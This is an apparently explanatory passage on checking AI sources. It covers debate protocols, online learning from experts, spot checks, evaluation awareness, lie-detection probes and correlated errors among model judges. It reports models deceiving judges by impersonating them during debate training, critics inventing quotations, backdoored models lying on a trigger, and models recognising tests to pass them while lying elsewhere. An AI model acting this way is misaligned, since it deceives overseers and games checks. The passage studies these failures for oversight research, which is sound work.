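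The task is harder if both models are very accurate. Suppose one is wrong about one protein in a million and the other about two in a million. A sample of a thousand proteins would probably contain no errors. The researcher only needs to look at proteins on which the models disagree, but these are too rare to find by chance. A dishonest prover could also suggest only the ones that favour one model. Canetti and colleagues devised a procedure that lets her draw a random sample of the disagreements with the provers' help and be confident that it is fair.

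The main result applies when every prediction is simply right or wrong and all inputs are equally likely. For any ε above zero, the learner can, with high probability, choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, and she checks the truth only once. The amount of communication with the provers grows in proportion to 1 + 1/ε², multiplied by a fixed power of the input length. With other measures of error and other distributions of inputs, the guarantee weakens to a factor of 3 + ε. A learner with only one prover would have to check almost every possible input to do as well.

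The provers may have to do an exponential amount of work. Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can avoid this, even if everyone can read the models' code, if certain standard problems are as hard as computer scientists believe. The learner must also be able to choose which input to check. If she can only collect random examples with their correct answers, she needs about a million of them to come within one in a million of the better model's error rate.

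### Debate and cross-examination

An argument in words has no fixed list of steps to rerun. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, and whichever one convinces the judge is rewarded. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that training the systems to win would also train them to tell the truth.

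*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates debate with a large change to a program. System A wrote the change, and system B looks for faults in it. B claims that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. A goes through the function line by line to show that the result is right. B objects that one line calls a library that doesn't behave as A says, and A cites the library's documentation. B replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one installed. The judge can check the version number without reading the rest of the program.

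In a debate, the two systems divide the problem into smaller parts, which the questioner did herself when she followed a disagreement about a formula. With unlimited computing power, debaters can convince an efficient judge of the right answer to any problem in the class PSPACE. Selectors that use no randomness are also limited to problems in PSPACE.

A debater may try to avoid losing by changing what its words mean. Suppose A claims that a program never lets anyone in without a valid login. If B points out a built-in test account, A can say that a test account counts as a valid login. If B instead argues that valid logins are easy to guess, A can say that it meant only customers' passwords. Each reply sounds reasonable alone, but the two rely on different meanings of "valid login".

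In 2020, Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination to prevent this. B may question a separate copy of A that has seen the debate only up to an earlier point. If B asks whether test accounts count as valid logins, the copy can't tell which answer will help A later. The judge can compare its answer with what A says in the main debate. The copy doesn't have to be honest, but it must not know how the debate continued. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, again for debaters with unlimited computing power.

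### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest one can exploit this with an obfuscated argument. Such an argument contains a flaw that neither side can find, even though both may know it exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

The standard example is showing that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, though the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. Similar tests are fast even for enormous numbers, but nobody knows a fast way to factor numbers that large.

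Suppose A claims that a number is prime, when it is the product of two primes with 300 digits each. A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. B has run a primality test and knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. Whichever range B picks, A divides it into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. B would have to guess right about 300 times in a row to reach a false statement that the judge could check.

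The judge can't solve this by ruling against A whenever B says it is sure a flaw exists, because a dishonest B could always say that. Hirahara's selectors avoid this problem by assuming that the honest oracle answers every smaller question correctly, including questions about which range contains a factor.

### Three replies and what they assume

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2023 by requiring a complete argument. In doubly-efficient debate, A must be able to write out every step in a form that a person could check, and B must be able to go through all the steps and point to a wrong one. The judge looks at only a small, fixed number of the steps. In their example of a model that drafts legal contracts, a person would judge the same number of sentences however long the contract was. The honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation (formally, polynomial time),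 even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

This excludes A's argument about the prime number, because nobody could write out a check of every possible factor. It also gives up much of debate's appeal. For the program, A would have to document in advance how and why every piece of code works, instead of defending only the parts B attacked.

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, the systems again argue about one part of a claim at a time. A still divides its claim into parts, but B now estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. A then picks a part and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. A's reward is larger the further off B's estimate proves to be, and human judgement decides the last round.

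If just one of the ten ranges contains a factor, B gives each of A's ten claims a 90% chance of being true and still concludes that the number isn't prime, since it is sure that one claim is false. A doesn't know which claim is false either. The claim A picks is probably true, so B's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and A gains little.

But the same estimates could defeat an honest argument. If the number really were prime, all ten claims would be true, but B could still give each a 90% chance and again be off by only ten points. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest A only if its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. An argument with ten parts that must all be true has a ρ of 10. One that rests on a large majority of many pieces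 of evidence has a much lower ρ.

The protocol errs on the side of rejecting claims, because an honest argument may lose if it is unstable, while a false argument doesn't win on average, whether or not it is stable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that B needs only somewhat more computation than A, but the extra work grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts at each stage. With ten parts, that factor is more than a billion. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and B's winning strategy depends on A's. The main theorem in the earlier preprint was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found the mistake and corrected it in the 2026 version.

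*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol. A divides its claim into parts and says which are true. B can object that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few parts, and A loses if the objection is right. Otherwise B picks a part at random, using probabilities it calculates from the structure of the argument. They repeat this for a set number of stages, and then the judge checks the last part herself.

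One example is a claim that counts as true if most published papers on a subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and A says that 66 qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so A is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. B doesn't need to know which ones, because picking one of the 66 at random gives it about a one in four chance of finding a false statement. If A instead said that only 50 papers qualified, a single false statement could change the result, and B might have just a one in fifty chance of picking it. B can object that such an argument is too sensitive to a single error.

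The measure of sensitivity is equivalent to the stability in prover-estimator debate. When A claims two thirds of the papers, ρ is about 4. In a debate with *d* stages, B catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*, which is one in 64 when ρ is 4 and there are three stages. Running the debate 300 times would catch a false claim more than 99% of the time and require 300 human judgements. Checking every part at every stage would require 99 × 99 × 99, or 970,299, judgements.

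This guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for either side, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same argument if it uses human judgements without any information about how people reach them. Finding a flaw reliably takes a number of judgements roughly proportional to ρ*ᵈ*. If every part of an argument must be true, ρ equals the number of parts, and sampling saves almost no work compared with checking them all. So the protocol allows the judge to reject arguments like the one about the prime number, but it doesn't find the flaw in them.

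An honest A must still be able to answer every smaller question that comes up, and both sides must accept how the parts support the conclusion. The judge must also decide the final small question correctly.

### Do judges choose the right side more often?

Early experiments suggested that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises these experiments. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. In 2024, however, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the text. The same year, a Google DeepMind team found that debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

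Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer that may be wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares the two on disputed factual claims. All five types of judge were more accurate with debate, in one case by 19 percentage points. The most accurate judges, at 78.5%, were language models role-playing particular people whose descriptions the debaters had seen.

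*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debates in which the judge had all the information. One copy of a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and another, as critic, could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The study scored the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

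| Debaters and judge | Task | Change compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

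In the three successful pairings, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. These pairings differed from the other two in that the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the judge did less checking once there was a critic, and tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that further exchanges after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference, which doesn't fit well with the idea that debaters expose a lie by pursuing it over many rounds.

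Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent test with human judges. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, each in three turns of up to 100 words. Across five versions of the procedure, 507 participants each judged one case, choosing a statement before and after reading the arguments. The table also includes several language models that judged debates on the same statements.

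| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct afterwards | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Accuracy in the consultancy group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. Only debate helped, but the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. Even after the debate, more than four in ten people in that group chose the false statement. Their confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Those who rated it at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of people who read a debate were that confident.

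The language models already knew most of the answers, so debate could add little and sometimes led them to abandon correct answers. Carro and colleagues also told some models to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The models may have been following the instruction, so this result is weak evidence of how debate affects a sincere mistake. No subject expert checked the statements, and the questions tested factual knowledge rather than long chains of reasoning.

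### Training systems to win

The debaters in these experiments hadn't trained against the judge, whereas the original proposal was to reward them for winning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) used this kind of reward on competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to convince a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In one version the model only wrote solutions, and in another it also played a critic who received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not in training.

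Without a critic, the model soon learned to deceive the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. The judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were right. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The critic raised the model's peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. But accuracy also held up after the peak, which matters more because someone without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

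This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They describe a parallel study by Wells and colleagues in which solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their own judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply kept the judge accurate for longer.

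When trained with the correct answers, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent or hard to change.

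## Can questions with known answers pick out the reliable source?

A questioner can check her sources directly by asking them test questions, meaning questions whose answers she already knows or will learn.

A questioner can detect a source that always lies with one easy test question, and a source that answers at random with a few more, but an adversarial source can pass every test and lie later. It helps if she eventually learns the answer to every question, including the ones that mattered, because she can then stop trusting any source that lied.

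### When she learns every answer

Suppose the questioner asks 16 AI systems each evening whether a software update will pass its overnight test. She must then make her own yes-or-no prediction, and she learns the result in the morning. One system is always right, but she doesn't know which. The other 15 may be adversarial and may coordinate.

The majority of all the systems could be wrong every night, so she drops every system that has ever been wrong and follows the majority of the rest. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) calls this the halving algorithm and credits Barzdin and Freivalds with studying the same kind of scheme in the 1970s. Whenever she makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining systems were wrong too, and she drops them all. Her first mistake leaves at most eight of the 16 systems, her second four, her third two and her fourth only the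 one that is always right. With *N* systems she makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes, so a thousand systems would lead to at most nine.

No fixed prediction rule can guarantee fewer than four mistakes with 16 systems, even if one of them is always right. The systems could give all 16 possible patterns of yes and no over the first four nights. Every prediction the rule made could then be wrong, and one system would still have been right on all four nights. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a more general lower bound, which also grows with the logarithm of the number of sources.

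Because the adversarial systems can't fake the test results, she needs only one reliable system, whereas a questioner who can rely only on the systems' answers needs an honest majority. If only one of five systems is honest, she makes at most two mistakes.

The bound limits how many mistakes she makes but not when she makes them. The 15 adversarial systems could answer correctly for years and then all lie on a night when a mistake would be disastrous, and she would drop them only after the damage was done.

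### When no source is always right

The halving algorithm fails once every system has made a mistake, because the questioner has no system left to follow. Littlestone and Warmuth solve this by reducing a system's influence after a mistake instead of dropping it. Each system starts with a weight of one. The questioner adds up the weights of the systems behind each answer, follows the answer with the larger total, and halves the weight of every system that was wrong.

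If the best of *n* systems makes *m* mistakes, she makes at most 2.41 × (*m* + log₂ *n*), as Charikar (2013) proves in *Learning from Experts*. Whenever she is wrong, the systems that were wrong hold at least half of the total weight. Halving their weights reduces the total by at least a quarter, so after *M* mistakes it is at most *n* × (3/4)*ᴹ*. The best system alone still has a weight of (1/2)*ᵐ*, and the total can't be smaller than that:

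(1/2)*ᵐ* ≤ *n* × (3/4)*ᴹ*.

Taking logarithms gives the bound. If the best of 16 systems is wrong ten times, she makes at most 33 mistakes, however many questions she asks.

She can bring the factor of 2.41 close to two by reducing the weights more gently, as *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows. A fixed rule can't guarantee a factor below two. If one system always says yes and the other always says no, she could be wrong every time, while the better system would be wrong at most half the time.

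She can avoid this by choosing at random. Each night she follows a single system, picked with probability proportional to its weight, and later cuts the weight of every system that was wrong by a quarter. By Charikar's formula, her expected number of mistakes is then at most 1.15*m* + 4 ln *n*, provided the result doesn't depend on her random pick. If the best of 16 systems makes 100 mistakes, the bound is about 126, compared with 250 without randomness. Random choice also suits answers she can't put to a vote, such as long plans.

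Littlestone and Warmuth also allow the best system to change over time, whereas the puzzles assume that a source never changes its type. In that version, no weight falls below a set minimum, so a system that improves can regain its influence. The bound grows with the number of changes.

These results hold even if the systems make correlated errors or coordinate with one another, but they guarantee only that she will do nearly as well as the best system. If all 16 make the same mistake, she will make it too. She also has to find out the right answers, and she may not learn for years whether a program contained a backdoor. Peer prediction is an attempt to do without the right answers by scoring sources against one another.

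### Checking a random sample

A questioner who can't check every answer may be able to check a few. If a source is wrong on a share *e* of questions and she checks *k* of its answers at random, the chance that she finds no error is (1 − *e*)*ᵏ*. If the source is wrong 5% of the time, 59 checks will find at least one error with a probability of about 95%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of catching an error | Checks for a 99% chance |
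|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For small error rates, the number of spot checks she needs for a 95% chance of finding an error is roughly three divided by the error rate. This number doesn't depend on how many questions she asks in total. Spot checks can find common errors quickly, but finding rare ones takes many more checks.

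She has to be more careful when she uses spot checks to choose among several sources, because the more she tests, the more likely it is that one passes by luck. If each of five systems is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes 59 checks is 22%.

Someone who checks a random tenth of an adversarial source's answers has a 10% chance of catching a single lie and a 65% chance of catching at least one lie out of ten. Spot checks therefore work against a source that has to lie repeatedly to succeed, but they are little use if one false answer about one program is enough.

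### When a source can recognise a test

The formula assumes that the source is as likely to be wrong on a test question as on any other. A source that recognises every test question can answer those correctly and lie on the rest, so it will pass any number of tests.

A source that recognises most of the tests is nearly as hard to catch as one that recognises all of them. Suppose a source answers correctly whenever it spots a test, lies on 5% of all other questions, and spots nine tests out of ten. Its error rate on tests is then 0.5%. The 59 checks have about a 26% chance of catching it, and she needs 598 to raise that chance to 95%.

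Language models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which nine frontier models sorted 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random transcript from real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that frontier models do better than chance at this task, but the best one did worse than a simple human baseline.

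A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments in which recognition and behaviour varied partly independently. It also cites a study of covert misbehaviour in which models misbehaved less when they reasoned explicitly about being tested. Removing that reasoning could make them misbehave more. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness was measured.

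What a model writes doesn't reliably show whether it has noticed a test. *EvalDetectBench* reports that models without written reasoning mention the possibility of a test less than 1% of the time. Yet *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

A source can pass tests without recognising them if it lies only in response to something the tests leave out. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes models that Kretschmar and colleagues had trained to answer true-or-false questions wrongly only when the prompt began with a trigger, such as a male first name or a formal greeting. If the trigger appeared in one real question in 10,000, a questioner would need to check the answers to about 30,000 randomly chosen real questions for a 95% chance of finding a wrong one.

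The best defence is for the questioner to collect answers to real questions first and only then choose which to check. The source can't recognise the tests, because they haven't been chosen when it answers. But the questioner is able to check only some answers, and a source that knows which ones can tell the truth there and lie about the rest.

### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

Another approach is to look for signs of lying in what a model does next. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues tried this in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) by asking the model unrelated questions after a suspected lie. To exclude honest mistakes, they counted the earlier wrong answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly when asked in the ordinary way.

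After a model made a claim, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in London, the researchers asked it 48 fixed yes-no questions, resetting the conversation after each one so that its replies wouldn't influence one another. Ten were factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. Another 24 were about lying, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?" The other 14 had no clear answer, and included a request to pick yes or no at random and a sentence in an invented language. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, then turned the replies into a probability that the model had just lied.

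The researchers fitted the formula to 1,792 true and false answers from GPT-3.5, which they had instructed either to be honest or to lie. The method therefore needs questions with known answers only for training. Afterwards, the questioner can test a claim without knowing whether it is true. The researchers then tried the formula, unchanged, on other kinds of lie.

| Kind of lie | AUROC |
|---|---|
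| On instruction, about subjects not used in training | Above 0.99 |
| On instruction, about one topic only | 0.98 |
| By versions of GPT-3 trained to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| To achieve a goal in a role play, such as selling an unhealthy breed of dog | 0.76 |
| To agree with a wrong answer that the user suggested | 0.42 |

Using the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of its replies raised the last figure to 0.74. Asking GPT-3.5 "Did you just lie?" was useless because it never admitted lying.

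The method has to rely on some regularity in how models behave, because a single source that follows no rule can't be made to reveal anything. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the formula's output correlated closely (0.84 to 0.96) with the chance that the model would lie in its next answers. The formula could falsely flag a model that was prompted to lie but hadn't yet done so, and miss a model that had lied once but would be truthful from then on. This is a serious weakness because an adversarial system may lie about one program and answer everything else honestly.

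### How lie detectors do on newer tests

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a collection of lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, which anyone can download, across seven situations. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that in many of these situations, both the unrelated questions and a leading type of probe did little better than chance. A probe is a classifier that looks for signs of lying in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer.

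*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested more kinds of probe on four of the benchmark's datasets. The table gives the AUROC for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The middle column is for a simple probe trained on other lies. The last column is for a probe trained on half of the dataset in question, using the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

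| What the model lied about | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, for instance whether it is human, on instruction | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knew the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question asked for a harmful purpose | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knew how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, because it means the probe rated an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie 87% of the time. Reversing the scores would make them useful, just as reversing a liar's answers does, but it would also ruin the probe's good results in the first row. The questioner would have to know which kind of lie she was dealing with to decide whether to reverse them. The problem was less severe on another model, Gemma-2-27B, where a similar probe scored 0.35 on the same kind of lie.

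The last column suggests that the activations contain a signal, but using it requires labelled examples of the right kind of lie. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, reached a similar conclusion from ten datasets. A standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results.

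Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute question whether some of the models in such tests are lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the words without believing anything about the sky. They therefore trained 13 models that mention a hidden fact in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form, but when asked the user's gender, it says it doesn't know.

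They compared these models with the same underlying models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Models prompted to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

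The 2023 method did no better than chance on the trained models. A language model that read their reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had used the same reasoning to check that the trained models held the hidden beliefs, which favours a detector that reads it. Among 31 models prompted to lie, all the detectors worked better on more capable models, which is encouraging, but nobody had trained these models to evade detection. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may help as one tool among several but can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

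Some detectors scored much higher in Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition that Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric ran in July 2026. The research group EleutherAI, one of 19 competing teams, reports results on two validation sets covering models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. The method of asking unrelated questions averaged an AUROC of 0.567. EleutherAI's detector reached 0.926 from the conversation alone and 0.945 with access to the model's internals. Another team, SAIN, beat both scores on the last day, with about 0.95 and 0.97. The final ranking was to depend on unpublished test data.

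EleutherAI's detector is mostly a fact-checker. A smaller, trusted model first answers the question without seeing the suspect model's answer. It then breaks that answer into claims and judges whether any are false or misleading. This works well for obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that Somalia is a type of pasta. It is much less useful when the suspect model is more knowledgeable than the trusted one, and the questioner started with that same disadvantage.

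The judge can catch some lies even when the wording of the reply gives no clue. EleutherAI took 120 trivia questions, half of which the suspect model could reliably answer, and paired each with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three judge models separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76. They seem to have relied on whether they could answer the question themselves, since one judge's ability to answer predicted the suspect's with an AUROC of about 0.82. This test would not catch false denials of secret or specialised knowledge.

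Probes remained unreliable in the competition too. All five that EleutherAI tested afterwards gave reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset. The researchers also warn that current benchmarks mostly contain single false statements. An AI agent on a long task could deceive its user by leaving things out or giving a distorted account of the evidence, without making a clearly false claim. For example, a system reviewing the program could leave out the function that contains the backdoor and describe all the others accurately.

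## Is agreement among models evidence that they are right?

A questioner without test questions can still compare her sources' answers. If five AI systems report that the program contains a backdoor, she will probably feel surer than if only one does. How much surer she should be depends on whether the systems tend to make the same mistakes. This issue didn't arise in the search for a truth-teller among adversarial sources, because truth-tellers were assumed never to be wrong, but real models make honest errors.

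### What independence is worth

Suppose each of the five systems answers yes-no questions correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. The majority is right if at least three systems are. All five are right with probability 0.8⁵, exactly four with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, and exactly three with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2². These add up to about 94%. With nine such systems, the majority is right 98% of the time.

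The Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785, assumes that one answer is objectively correct and that each juror independently picks it with a probability above one half (Lago, Castellana and Nemše, *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems*, 2026). Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more accurate as the jury grows. If jurors are usually wrong, the majority is less accurate than a single juror. For example, five independent systems that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time.

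Unanimity is stronger evidence than a bare majority. The probability that all five systems answer yes is 0.8⁵ if the true answer is yes and 0.2⁵ if it is no, so a unanimous yes is 1,024 times as likely when yes is correct. If the questioner had thought the two answers equally likely, she can now be 99.9% sure that the answer is yes.

### What shared errors take away

Now suppose that on 30% of questions, all five systems repeat the same textbook's answer, which is right 80% of the time. They answer the other questions independently, as before. Each system is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 90% of the time. A unanimous yes is about eight times as likely when the correct answer is yes as when it is no, so it should make her 89% sure instead of 99.9%. More systems would help a little, but the majority could never be right more than 94% of the time, because on 6% of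 questions they would all repeat the textbook's mistake.

The correlation *r* between two systems' errors measures this overlap. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both systems are wrong on exactly the same questions. In the textbook example it is 0.3. If *N* systems each have a chance *e* of being wrong, and every pair has correlation *r*, the share of systems that are wrong on a question has variance

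*e*(1 − *e*)/*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

The first part is the variance for *N* independent systems. The second part comes from the pairs, since each system shares some of its variation with the *N* − 1 others. Dividing *N* by the second part gives the effective number of sources:

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

With fifteen models and *r* = 0.3, the effective number of models is 15/5.2, or about three. Adding more models can't raise it above 1/*r*, which here is 3.3.

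The effective number shows how much independent evidence the votes contain, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) warns that it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. Suppose three systems answer ten questions. All three are right on four. On each of the other six, exactly two are wrong, and each pair is wrong together on two questions. Every system then gets six questions right, but the majority gets only four. Yet *r* is just 0.17 and the effective number is 2.25, so one would expect voting to help.

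### Copies of one model

If copies of one model make all the same mistakes, *r* is 1 and any number of them count as one source. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how close real copies come to this. They asked 28 language models to approve or reject 1,557 items already known to be right or wrong: factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs, and answers that were either true or common misconceptions. Each model judged every item four times, three of those times with some randomness in its output, giving 174,384 votes in total.

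Li and Hai estimated a "latent" correlation, which treats each vote as an underlying score that the model turns into a yes or no. It is usually higher than *r*, so it can't replace *r* in the formula for the effective number. Running the same model again gave almost no new evidence. The median latent correlation between repeated runs was 1.00, and taking the majority of three runs reduced their measure of loss by only 0.001 on average.

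For open-weight models from different families, the latent correlation was about 0.6. Li and Hai's simplest formula, which treats all models as interchangeable, implies that if each such model is right 80% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 14% of the time, even with an unlimited number of models.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards that rank models. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two picked the same wrong option when both were wrong.

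| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independent models would agree more often than random choice suggests. A tempting wrong answer can still mislead a questioner, whatever its cause.

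Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict agreement. Allowing for the other features, models from the same developer picked the same wrong option more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also agreed more often. If two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their predicted agreement is 5 points higher on HuggingFace and 13.5 points higher on Helm. Choosing accurate models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee different mistakes. For example, a Google model and a model from the company Writer picked the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

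*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend with a different measure. Its similarity score measures how much more often two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-no questions agree 82% of the time. If two such models instead agree 91% of the time, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

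Hossain and colleagues tested newer models as judges that chose the better of two answers. The table shows results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark that supplies the correct choice.

| Judges | Average accuracy | *r* | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
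| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from three different companies, yet their errors were more alike than the three Gemini models' errors. These figures imply that when one leading model is wrong, each of the other two is also wrong about 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, the rate would be about 8%.

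Wrong labels in the benchmark could account for part of this. If a label is wrong, accurate judges will all disagree with it and appear to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random and found that this barely changed the correlation among open-weight judges. But those judges make many errors, so a few bad labels matter less. For a judge that is right 92% of the time, bad labels could make up a large share of its apparent errors. Bad labels may also exaggerate the trend with accuracy in the two 2025 studies.

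### Judges that favour similar models

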